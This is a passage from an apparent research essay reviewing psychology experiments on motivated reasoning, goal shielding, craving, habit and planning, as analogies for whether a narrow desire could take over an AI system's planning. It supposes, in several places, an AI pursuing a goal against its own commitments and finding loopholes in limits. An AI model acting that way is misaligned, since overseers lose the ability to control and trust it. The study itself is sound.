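Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random what each person will want. Messick and Sentis told people that one worker had earned $25 for seven hours and another had worked ten hours, then asked what the ten-hour worker should be paid. People who were told that they were the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those told that it was someone else said $30.29. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, cite this as evidence that people's sense of fairness is biased in their own favour.

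Those three economists and legal scholars had already worked with Colin Camerer on a more elaborate test, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist David Autor describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each knew the other had the same pages. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award.

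They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. They made sealed bids every five minutes and settled at the midpoint if the bids overlapped. Each round without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. If they never agreed, the driver paid the judge's actual award of $30,560.

Some people learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony. Others learned it only after they had read the testimony and written down their judgements, just before the bargaining began. Both groups had the same money at stake, but only the first group could read the testimony with a favoured side in mind. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle.

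In earlier experiments, pairs settled less often when their guesses about the judge's award were further apart, but some other difference between pairs could have caused both the gap and the failure to settle. In this experiment, the researchers changed the bias directly by varying when people learned their roles. Chance decided who played which part, so the motorcyclists had no better grounds than the drivers for expecting a large award.

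The rules of the game also show why a gap between the two guesses prevents agreement. Suppose the motorcyclist expects the judge to award *P* and the driver expects *D*. Going to the judge will cost each of them $25,000 in fees. On the first bid, then, the motorcyclist should accept anything above *P* − 25,000, and the driver should pay anything below *D* + 25,000. A payment that suits both exists only if

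*P* − *D* < 50,000.

After *k* failed bids, each side has already lost $5,000 × *k* and can't save that money by settling. The condition then becomes

*P* − *D* < 50,000 − 10,000*k*.

In the 1997 experiment, which used the same case, the ten pairs who never settled had guesses $41,800 apart on average. That gap is just small enough for a pair to agree on the first bid. After one failure, the largest gap that allows agreement is $40,000, so the pair can agree only if one of them changes their mind. The 39 pairs who settled had guesses only $6,562 apart on average, and a pair with that gap could still agree on the fifth bid.

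Babcock and colleagues ran this later experiment to see whether they could remove the bias. Business students bargained in 49 pairs for points towards a course grade. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the testimony. One of these pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%). The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $4,676 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,783 in the others.

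The instructions may have helped narrow the gap between the two sides' guesses. Motorcyclists read that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and drivers read that judges often award more than defendants expect, so students could have closed the gap by correcting their guesses as advised. The researchers also admit that students might have responded to cues about the experiment's purpose. But in their earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had no effect on the bias or the settlement rate. People expected their opponents to be biased and thought they themselves were immune.

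The effect of knowing one's role has held up less well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. When they compared the original effect with no effect statistically, most of the weight shifted to no effect. They still judge the replication successful, partly because people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully explained the drop in settlements. That judgement is generous, since there may have been very little drop to explain.

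In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), a review of their own studies, Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively, which is close to what Kunda proposed. The motorcyclist and the driver have read the same pages, but each gives more weight to the pages that help their own side.

### Avoiding and forgetting bad news

People can also avoid learning bad news. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007, participants chose between two payments, and their choice also determined what a stranger would get. When participants could see that taking the larger payment would hurt the stranger, most took the smaller one. Others saw only their own payments but could reveal the stranger's by clicking a button at no cost. Many of them took the larger payment without clicking.

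Someone who cared nothing for the stranger wouldn't click either. But if the experimenters choose at random who sees the stranger's payments, both groups should contain about the same proportion of generous people. Some of those who didn't click would probably have given up the money if they had known. They may have wanted not to know, or they may have done what took the least effort. Either way, their beliefs needn't have been biased, because a person can choose not to click while correctly believing that she might be hurting someone.

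Even when bad news reaches people, its effect may not last. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on how they had done in a test and followed their beliefs over time. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while bad feedback lowered people's opinion of themselves at first but then its effect faded. A month later, people also remembered bad feedback less accurately than good feedback. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias. Kunda had suspected that a wish to be accurate could make people more biased if they already favoured a conclusion, but here it seems to have made them less biased.

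Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, gave men and women feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills. Before the feedback, the men were more optimistic about their performance than the women, especially in maths. Much of this gap remained a week later, particularly among people who had received bad feedback. The researchers concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well.

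Another, simpler explanation for rosy memories is that people enjoy thinking about their successes, and each time they do, the memory becomes easier to recall. A person could come to overrate herself this way without trying to protect her opinion of herself. Byrnes would still say valence was responsible, because it kept her attention on the pleasant memory, but she would not have been reasoning towards a conclusion.

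The wider evidence suggests that selective memory is a fairly minor cause of bias. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that when other researchers pooled many experiments on memory, people were better at remembering information that suited their preferences, but the effect was small and varied a lot between experiments. Newer work has also found that selective memory often doesn't matter much. This counts somewhat against Kunda's account, in which the search through memory causes much of the bias.

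People also tend to choose reading and company that agree with them, though again this varies. Highly prejudiced people, for example, pay close attention to information that contradicts a stereotype so that they can explain it away. An experimenter who counts both avoiding and studying unwelcome information as signs of motivated reasoning will find it in nearly any response to that information.

### Two readers of the same study

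Hutmacher and colleagues think the clearest evidence comes from how people evaluate information once they have it. People rate a study's methods more highly when they like its results. But a reader with no desires could give the same ratings.

Suppose a study reports that a new policing scheme reduces burglary. Ruth thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance the scheme worked, and Omar thought there was a 20% chance. They agree that half of all such studies are sound. They also agree that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, while a flawed one is no better than tossing a coin. Let *s* be the probability that a sound study would report success. For Ruth,

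*s* = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and for Omar,

*s* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A flawed study would report success with probability 0.5. Since sound and flawed studies are equally common, the probability that this one is sound, given that it reported success, is

*s* / (*s* + 0.5).

This comes to 60% for Ruth and 34% for Omar. Omar thinks much less of the methods than Ruth does, though they have read the same pages. He hasn't made a mistake, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad study, and he may not even mind whether the scheme works.

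Ruth and Omar both become more confident that the scheme itself works. Averaged over sound and flawed studies, a report of success has probability 0.7 if the scheme works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Ruth's confidence therefore rises from 80% to 90%, and Omar's from 20% to 37%. If Omar had instead become more certain that the scheme was useless, this calculation would not have justified the change, although one with more complicated assumptions might.

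The calculation also takes Omar's 20% for granted. If he reached that figure by closing every favourable article without reading it, his wishes have already biased it, and reasoning correctly from it won't remove the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues describe another standard, under which people should judge a study's methods regardless of whether they like the result. They point out that experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which one they should follow.

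Much research on political reasoning has trouble separating what people want to be true from what they already believe. An experimenter might show Democrats and Republicans a study whose result, chosen at random, either suits or embarrasses their party. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that such designs often can't isolate the effect of motive, because a result that suits the party usually also fits what its members already believe. To isolate that effect, an experiment has to vary what people want to be true while holding fixed their existing beliefs and anything else that would affect their judgement. Tappin and his co-authors left open the possibility that motives do affect reasoning.

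The legal dispute comes close to meeting their requirement, because the researchers assigned the desires at random before anyone had an opinion about the case. Autor also describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky that instead changed what people expected and left their goals alone. Volunteers played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft. All of them had to try to get a confession and to judge correctly whether the suspect was guilty. The experimenters told some that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were.

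The detectives who expected guilt were more likely to find it, which is partly reasonable given what they had heard. But other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, compared with 30% when the detective had expected innocence. This difference could fairly easily be chance (*p* < 0.08). The listeners also thought suspects sounded more defensive when the detective had expected guilt. So an expectation may affect how someone asks questions, and the answers may then seem to confirm it, even if the person doesn't particularly want it to be true.

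Experimenters who can't control what people believe can measure it instead. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study. Some people rated the methods without knowing the study's results, and their ratings provide a baseline because the results couldn't have influenced them. Both beliefs and preferences biased the ratings. This is better evidence for an effect of desire than most studies provide, but a person may believe a policy works because she wants it to, or support it because she believes it works, so asking about belief and support separately doesn't fully separate the effects of belief and desire.

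A similar argument concerns whether people change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Several experiments suggest that they do, but critics have argued that the experiments' design alone produces the pattern. One way to check is to ask about neutral events, which nobody hopes for or dreads. If people's beliefs about those change just as unevenly, desire can't be the explanation. Burton and colleagues claimed in 2022 to have found this asymmetry for neutral events, but Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reported that they could not replicate it.

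Sommer and colleagues have suggested that desires may not affect the final step of changing a belief. On this view, people choose what to read and how hard to criticise it, and their beliefs then follow involuntarily from whatever they have not rejected. If so, Byrnes was right to place the bias in what people attend to and not in how the world-model learns.

### Numerical ability

If people must construct a justification for the conclusion they want, those who are better at it might be more biased. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with tables of numbers that are easy to misread. Suppose 300 patients with a rash use a new cream, and 200 get better while 100 get worse. Another 100 patients don't use it, and 80 get better while 20 get worse. Only 67% of the cream's users recovered, compared with 80% of the others, so the cream may be doing harm. A reader who notices the 200 recoveries but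 doesn't compare the proportions could miss this.

Kahan and colleagues showed some people a table like this about a skin cream and others the same kind of table about gun control and crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table. On the gun control table, their skill helped them mostly when the correct answer suited their politics. When the tempting but wrong answer suited their politics, they often settled for it. So liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about the gun control table than those who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy".

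Their explanation is that people who can do the calculation save it for results they want to reject. This combines two ideas that Hutmacher and colleagues set out separately. People may reason differently about unwelcome information, or they may reason in the usual way but do more of it. The lopsided stopping rules described earlier are an example of the second. But the Bayesian objection applies here too. Someone who already believes that gun control reduces crime has a reason to check a table that seems to contradict her, and if she can't do the arithmetic, checking won't help her.

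In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for the same effect in a large, representative American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Evidence from a sample like this deserves more weight than a striking result from one experiment, so motivated numeracy now looks doubtful as a general rule.

Hutmacher and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether ability protects people from bias. In some studies, people with better scientific reasoning or more open-minded habits of thought were less biased, while in others people used their abilities to defend what they already believed. Still other studies found no stable differences between people that would predict who is more biased. It would therefore be a mistake to assume from research on people that a more capable AI system will be either more biased or less biased.

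### Essays against one's own view

Kunda's suggestion that people infer a threat from their own unease relied partly on a classic experiment about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. In the induced-compliance version, people write an essay defending a view they reject. The experimenter tells some of them to write it and stresses to the others that they are free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who felt free will shift their opinions more, since they can't excuse the essay by saying they had no choice.

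In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and many colleagues reported a replication by laboratories in several countries. People who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own view did not shift their opinions significantly more than people who felt they had little choice. But people who wrote such an essay ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote a neutral one.

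So writing the essay appears to change opinions, but not for the reason the theory gives. A person who spends ten minutes thinking of arguments for a higher tuition fee may find some of them convincing, even if she feels no unease. The result weakens Kunda's evidence about unease. It also matters for similar experiments on language models, because a model that shifts towards a view after arguing for it may only be responding to the arguments it has just written.

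One failed replication of a classic method doesn't discredit the whole field. Hutmacher and colleagues say that researchers have reproduced the basic finding that people's conclusions lean towards what they want, in many settings and with many kinds of measure. But if all those designs fail to separate the effects of desires from those of existing beliefs, repeating them won't solve the problem. The reviewers call for both better designs and more replications.

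### Which desires have this effect

Psychologists also don't know which desires bias people. The obvious candidates involve a person's idea of who she is, such as her politics or her opinion of her own abilities. When a coffee drinker hears that coffee is unhealthy, she may look for flaws in the research because she enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker has become part of how she thinks of herself. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards the view that a belief's importance to a person's identity determines how strongly she will defend it, but they say nobody has shown this in every case.

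If people reason in a motivated way only to protect an idea of themselves, the human evidence would apply to an AI model only if the model had something similar. But people show a comparable bias in abstract learning tasks, in which they choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards, and nothing about themselves is at stake. Palminteri and Lebreton, who reviewed this work, leave open whether the same brain mechanism produces both biases. If so, learning from reward might be enough to put an AI system at risk. Otherwise, the resemblance to reinforcement learning in AI may be superficial.

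People's biases also have limits. Enough contrary evidence can make a position so implausible that people give it up. When experimenters pay people to be accurate or tell them how biased they have been, the bias often shrinks, though it doesn't disappear.

None of these experiments required people to make and carry out a plan. The people with the blank strip acted on their wish when they waited and tested again, and the people who left the button alone may have acted on theirs, but each action took a single obvious step. Nobody had to choose between several ways of getting what they wanted, or find another way when the first one failed.

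In the legal dispute, the bias even made people worse at getting what they wanted. Suppose a motorcyclist expects a large award and turns down a first bid of $20,000. If she never settles, the judge awards her $30,560 and she loses $25,000 in fees. That leaves her $5,560, or about 56 cents in real money, when the offer she refused was worth $2. Someone planning skilfully to make money would have wanted an accurate idea of what the judge would do. To learn whether a desire can direct competent planning, an experimenter would have to measure how well people pursue what they want, and preferably whether they keep pursuing it after they have resolved to stop.

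## Experiments on goals taking hold of attention and planning in people

Psychologists have rarely tested whether a desire can direct skilful planning. More often, they have measured how an active goal affects the rest of a person's thinking. If wanting a drink uses abilities that people also need for reading or arithmetic, they should do worse at those tasks. Several groups report such effects. But a loud radio also makes people worse at arithmetic, so a drop in performance doesn't show that anyone was planning.

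### How one goal suppresses others

People pursuing one goal tend to suppress competing goals, an effect psychologists call goal shielding. James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski tested for it in six studies, reported in *Forgetting all else* (2002).

The evidence for shielding comes from reaction times. People recognise a word slightly faster if something related is already on their minds, and they should recognise it more slowly if they are suppressing the idea behind it. Suppose a student is committed to studying but would also like to get fit. A computer flashes the word "study", then shows "exercise", and she presses a key as soon as she recognises the second word. On other trials, it first flashes a neutral word, unrelated to her goals. If she takes 620 milliseconds to recognise "exercise" after the neutral word and 650 after "study", thinking about studying apparently made her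 suppress the idea of exercise. The neutral word is necessary because she might be slow to recognise "exercise" anyway.

The six studies consistently found that people suppressed competing goals. The strength of this suppression varied with people's commitment to the goal they were pursuing, their anxiety and depression, their need for a definite answer, and how tenaciously they pursued their goals. People suppressed another goal more if it served the same broader purpose as the one they were pursuing, and less if it helped them towards that one. So someone who has settled on running to get fit might find it harder to think of swimming, but not of buying running shoes. Suppressing competing goals also helped people to pursue and attain their own.

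This would explain a good deal about the drinker on Mill Street. If his wish for a drink worked like the goals in these studies, his resolution would fade from his mind, while the toothpaste would stay there because it took him toward a drink. But the people in these studies were committed to their goals, and he had committed himself to not drinking.

The slower responses may have little to do with motivation. In *Inhibition in goal systems*, McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008) propose an explanation based on how memory works. If you learn a list of fruits and then practise recalling "orange", "banana" becomes harder to recall. Studying and exercise may be two items on the student's mental list of things she means to do, so recalling one makes the other harder to recall. This would also fit the finding about goals with a shared purpose, since they would be on the same list.

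### Goals and executive control

Executive control is the limited mental capacity for holding, updating and switching between pieces of information. People need it to plan, resist automatic responses and notice mistakes in a text. *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function* (Marien, Custers and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a goal can take up this capacity without the person knowing.

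In six experiments, researchers activated a goal in people by showing them something too briefly for them to notice. The goal was socialising, doing well academically, or something that mattered to that person in particular. People then did worse at unrelated tasks that needed executive control, such as holding back an automatic response or finding errors in a text, but no worse at tasks that didn't need it. The impairment didn't depend on how motivated people were to do the task, and it was stronger when they personally valued the goal.

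Marien and colleagues conclude that the goal takes over executive control in order to advance itself. Their results support the claim that the goal takes up executive capacity, but they don't show that this capacity is used to pursue the goal. Someone thinking about friends might be working out how to meet them on Friday, picturing their faces, or trying to put them out of her mind. Any of these would make her worse at finding errors in a text.

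There are also doubts about priming, the method of showing someone a word or image to influence what they think or do next. Some of its best-known results have failed to replicate. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the most famous case, a 1996 report by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows that students walked more slowly after working with words related to old age. In two studies of 30 students each, the groups differed by 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical student's speed is from the average). Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the same comparison in 1998 and found differences of only 0.25 and 0.29, too small to rule out chance. Doyen and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect in 2012.

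Small studies like the original two can easily exaggerate. With 15 students in each group, chance alone makes the measured difference vary from one experiment to the next by about

√(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.37 standard deviations.

By convention, the difference must be about twice this, or 0.75, to count as statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.25, an experiment of this size would find a difference that large only about one time in ten, and it would then overstate the effect at least threefold. Journals that mostly publish significant results would therefore report large effects even where the true effects were small.

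Some priming effects are less doubtful than others. *Priming Behavior* (2023) describes earlier reviews that pooled many experiments. One found that priming people with words for a trait affects their impressions of others, as when "rude" and "stab" make someone seem more hostile. Another found that words shown too briefly to notice still affect how people process the meaning of what they see next. Goal shielding requires only effects of about this size, on how quickly people recognise words. Marien and colleagues make the stronger claim that a word nobody noticed can disrupt a demanding task.

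But the comparison with AI doesn't depend on whether people notice the word. Marien and colleagues found a similar impairment when people were aware of the goal, and the drinker almost certainly noticed that he wanted a drink. Independent laboratories would need to repeat the experiments with conscious goals before we could rely on them.

### Craving and working memory

Elaborated intrusion theory, developed by David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May, gives a more detailed account of how desire uses a person's mental capacity. *An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders* summarises the theory, which began as an explanation of drug and alcohol dependence but treats craving as an extreme form of ordinary desire, involving the same mental processes.

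Suppose a woman who is trying to give up chocolate walks past a bakery. The smell, her hunger and her associations with bakeries all affect her before she is aware of wanting anything. In the theory, none of this counts as a desire yet. Then a thought of chocolate cake comes, apparently from nowhere. Because she associates cake so strongly with pleasure, she dwells on the thought, picturing the icing and imagining the taste. This is pleasant for a moment, but it also reminds her that she has no cake, so she goes on imagining it.

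These images occupy working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about now. Experimenters can therefore test the theory by giving the woman something else to picture. If she needs her visual working memory to picture the cake, the new image should weaken her craving.

*A Role for Mental Imagery* reviews laboratory studies in which people's food cravings weakened when they imagined a rainbow, moved their eyes or hands, watched a changing pattern of visual noise, made shapes out of modelling clay, or played Tetris. Their images of food usually became less vivid as well. The most effective tasks used the same sense as the images. This is evidence that the images were sustaining the craving, because otherwise any distraction might have worked equally well.

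According to the review, nobody had shown that the loss of vividness causes the craving to weaken. Someone playing Tetris may have less time to think about food, which could make both her craving and her images fade.

Similar experiments with alcohol have had less consistent results. In *The reducing effect of visuospatial cognitive load on alcohol craving*, problem drinkers saw pictures of alcohol and then did a task that involved remembering a sequence of positions, which reduced their craving. An earlier study had found the reverse pattern, in which a demanding task helped only if people did it before recalling their own memories of drinking. The newer paper suggests that timing explains the difference, because a task can still interrupt a craving started by a few pictures, whereas a long session of recalling personal memories may let the craving develop fully. This is reasonable, but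 the two studies differed in so many ways that other explanations would fit too.

In Marien's experiments, a goal took capacity away from a task, while the imagery experiments showed that a task can take capacity away from a desire. Together, these results make it more likely that a desire uses abilities people also need for other purposes. These could include holding something in mind and imagining what isn't there, which people need for planning. But someone can picture a cake without working out where to buy one, whereas in Steven Byrnes's account the cake's appeal eventually leads them to ring the bakery. The imagery experiments measured how strongly people wanted the food and how vividly they pictured it, not whether they became better at getting it.

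### Unfinished goals and the effect of making a plan

*Brain clutter* (Bownds, 2010) describes one of E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister's experiments on how a goal affects people who haven't yet dealt with it. They primed people with the goal of being honest, then had them write about a time when they had been dishonest. Afterwards these people did worse at solving anagrams. The prime alone did not have this effect, nor did writing about their own dishonesty without the prime, or receiving the prime and writing about someone else's dishonesty. People seem to have been distracted by failing at a goal that was active in their minds.

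In *Consider it done!* (2011), Masicampo and Baumeister report that unfinished goals also cause intrusive thoughts while people are reading about something else, and keep words related to the goal on their minds. As they had expected, this interference disappeared when they let people make a specific plan for the goal, even though people had not yet achieved it. People's feelings about the goal didn't have to change. The people who later carried out their plans were also the ones who had stopped having intrusive thoughts. Masicampo and Baumeister conclude that a plan suspends the drive until the time the person has set for acting on it.

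The experimenters decided who could make a plan, so the plan probably did reduce the interference. The link between keeping to a plan and concentrating better on the reading is weaker evidence, because the experimenters couldn't control who made a plan in earnest. Conscientious people may do both, in which case we would learn little about the plans from the link.

The main finding creates a problem for anyone who uses distraction to detect recruitment. For example, two people who have given up alcohol might both want a drink on Friday. Anna has no idea how to get one, and she keeps losing her place in the report she is reading. Ben has told his wife that he will be working late, has cash in his pocket, and reads the report with full attention. An experimenter who measured intrusive thoughts or errors would conclude that the desire had a stronger hold on Anna. But only Ben has used his planning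 ability to satisfy it, and his finished plan is why he isn't distracted.

### When temptation strengthens a resolution

In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* describes Wolfgang Stroebe's goal conflict model, which is close to the idea that a desire automatically takes over a person's attention. Dieters want to enjoy food and also to lose weight. The smell of pizza makes them think about enjoying food and makes their diet harder to keep in mind, through the same kind of suppression that Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski studied. They then rate pizza more highly and see it as bigger than they would have without the smell.

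But some dieters succeed. In 2003, Friedman and Kruglanski, who had worked on goal shielding, joined Ayelet Fishbach to propose a theory in which, as In-Mind explains it, a tempting food can trigger the processes that lead to self-control. Someone who has often reminded herself of her diet when she saw cake may come to think of her diet whenever she sees cake. The stronger this association, the less likely she is to forget her diet when a craving comes.

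According to Medical Xpress (2009), counteractive self-control theory holds that people find a temptation less appealing when it is easily available and conflicts with a more important goal. On this theory, keeping chocolates in every room could make a dieter want them less. Her judgement of the chocolates would then be biased in favour of her diet. So even if we knew that a person's wishes had distorted her judgement, we wouldn't know whether the distortion favoured her craving or her resolution.

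People can also use planning against a craving. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) reports two field experiments with if-then plans, in which a person decides in advance what to do when a particular situation arises. A dieter might decide, "If I start thinking about crisps, I will ignore the thought." Such plans helped dieters protect their diets from cravings for junk food and athletes protect their goals from disruptive thoughts and feelings.

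These results count against the idea that a desire which attracts attention will also gain control of planning. Temptation can make someone look for a way to get the cake, or it can remind them of a plan for avoiding it. To predict which will happen, we would need to know what they have practised doing when they have the craving, as well as how strong it is.

### Habits that need no planning

A man can also end up in a bar without planning anything, because he has turned left at the same corner every evening for ten years. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor whose familiar surroundings triggered his usual route to his office building, even though he knew that builders had closed the door he normally used. When he reached it, he noticed his mistake and headed for another door, which habit alone could not have led him to do.

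*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains the difference in terms of reinforcement learning. A habitual, or model-free, learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought and tends to choose the action with the highest estimate. This takes little computation, but the estimates change only with experience. A planner, or model-based learner, uses her knowledge of each action's consequences to decide what to do. Planning takes more effort, but she can change course as soon as she learns that something has changed.

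The standard way to tell goal-directed actions from habits is the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn from tasting them again. If it presses less, it must be acting on what it knows about the lever and how much it now wants the pellets. If it presses as much as before, the experimenter calls the behaviour a habit. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

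Outside the laboratory, people sometimes behave like the heavily trained rats. In one experiment, moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the strength of that habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room.

The drinker's case differs from this test because a man who resolves to stop drinking still wants to drink, whereas the experimenter makes the rat stop wanting the pellets. If the man goes to the bar anyway, he may be deliberately planning to get something he wants, so breaking his resolution isn't evidence of habit. A better test would be to give him a drug that makes alcohol sickening. If he still turned left at the corner, habit would be the more likely explanation.

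### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether repeating an action often enough turns it into a habit that no longer depends on planning. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that this happened to people who pressed buttons for snacks over three days. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training and failed each time.

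In the first experiment, 74 students pressed a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant shock to the wrist on the same side. Some practised with each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it was safe. On average, students cut their responses for the safe wrist by 74%, compared with 2% for the other. Students who practised more weren't significantly less flexible. The next two experiments, with loud noises and with coins that lost their value, gave no clear evidence of habit formation either.

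The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's. In New York, people pressed buttons for M&Ms and corn chips. The group that trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times on average, and the group that trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Both groups shifted their effort away from that snack by similar amounts. The results were about four times as likely if the extra training made no difference to this shift as if it did. A parallel experiment in Amsterdam had similar results.

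People kept pressing to some extent for things that had lost their value, but extra training didn't make them do it more. De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Three days of training may also be too short to form one. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people in four laboratories, after publishing their analysis plan. They found no overall effect of training. When they looked for patterns afterwards, less stressed people seemed to become more habitual with training, while highly stressed people seemed habitual from the start. That pattern needs testing in a new experiment. *The degraded contingency test fails to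 detect habit induction in humans* used a different method, in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely. People with three days of extra training stopped pressing as readily as everyone else.

The clearest success came from an experiment outside the laboratory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a smartphone game in which they could land a spaceship on a planet at any time of day and look for gold worth real money. Each visit cost a little. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, the warehouse for storing gold filled up, so further visits that day earned nothing. Visits fell by an estimated 88% after short training, but by only 77% and 72% in the two groups with long training. However, a separate measure of how far each player adjusted showed no difference between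 short and long training.

The devaluation test itself can also mislead. Someone who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms may still want a few more and press the button to get them. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters who don't reduce the reward's value enough can mistake such goal-directed actions for habits. De Wit and colleagues object that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so it can't show whether someone who keeps pressing has a strong habit or weak control over ordinary habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a newer task that aims to separate these explanations and produces inflexible responses within about an hour. But one version excluded about half of its participants, and nobody has yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits in daily life.

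These failures show that people can repeat an action thousands of times and still adjust it to what they want. A drinker's hundredth visit to the bar might therefore involve as much choice as his tenth. But the experiments don't show that people were planning in any demanding sense, because to pass the test someone only has to know which button brings M&Ms and that she has had enough of them.

Habit and planning can also work together. *Hierarchical Action Control* considers how planning might use habits, as when a driver decides to visit her sister and then changes gear without thinking. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) proposes that habit can select a goal while planning works out how to reach it. For example, a man who has had a drink at six o'clock for years may think of having one when six comes. If his usual bar is closed, he looks up another, checks when the last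 bus leaves, and messages his wife. The comparison with AI requires something close to this, in which a habit that involves no planning itself leads to planning, and a test with a single button would not detect it.

### How to measure recruited planning

An experimenter could use puzzles to test whether a goal recruits people's planning or only distracts them. Suppose people normally solve seven out of ten puzzles about arranging to meet friends and seven out of ten about scheduling deliveries. The experimenter then makes them think about their friends. If this only distracts them, they might solve five of each kind. If the wish to see their friends directs their planning, they might solve five of the delivery puzzles but eight of the ones about meeting friends. The puzzles would have to take several steps. Otherwise, people might do better on the ones about friends only because words related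 to friends came to mind more quickly.

Researchers use the two-step task to estimate how much someone plans. In a typical version, a player chooses between a red and a blue spaceship. The red one goes to planet X 70% of the time and planet Y the other 30%, while the blue one does the reverse. Suppose she chooses red, lands on Y, and finds a reward there. A purely habitual player would choose red again, since red was followed by a reward. A player who plans would switch to blue, because it gives her a 70% chance of returning to Y. The experimenter can estimate how much she plans from how often she makes such switches. De Wit and colleagues report that people who plan more on this task also adjust better when a reward loses its value in devaluation tests, whereas estimates of their model-free learning, the tendency to repeat rewarded choices, are unrelated to how well they adjust.

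An experimenter could use this task to study recruitment by inviting people who have sincerely resolved to give up sweets. They would play some rounds for sweets and others for something they feel neutral about, and they could skip any round. If a craving only crowds out other thoughts, people with strong cravings should plan less in both kinds of round. If it recruits planning, they should plan well in the rounds for sweets, despite their resolution.

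The experimenter would also need to know whether participants still held to their resolution. A woman who has decided that her diet is over and then plans how to win sweets is pursuing a goal she accepts. Asking participants before and after each round would help, but they might say what they thought they should. A better check would be to let them deposit their own money at the start and lose some of it for every sweet they won. They could withdraw the deposit whenever they liked, so leaving it in place would be some evidence that they still wanted to keep their resolution.

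Three changes to the game would help rule out other explanations. If the experimenter closed the usual route to the sweets, a player relying on habit would keep trying it, while one who was planning would look for another route. If the player ate sweets until she was sick of them, she should stop planning to get more, unless something other than wanting them was driving her. And if she had to remember a string of numbers while playing, she should plan worse, because pursuing sweets would depend on abilities she also uses for other things.

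This would still miss the drinker's skill at getting around his own rules. To test that, the experimenter could let players limit themselves before the craving began, for example by locking the sweets away for certain rounds. Some players would probably leave gaps in these limits, and the experimenter could compare how quickly they found those gaps with how quickly they found equally obscure loopholes in the rounds for the neutral reward.

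## Addiction, conflicts of interest and other cases outside the laboratory

Addiction is closer to the AI case than any of these laboratory tasks. A person may sincerely resolve to stop and still keep using the drug, which often takes money, planning and other people's trust. Writers therefore often use addiction as an example of one narrow desire controlling a whole person.

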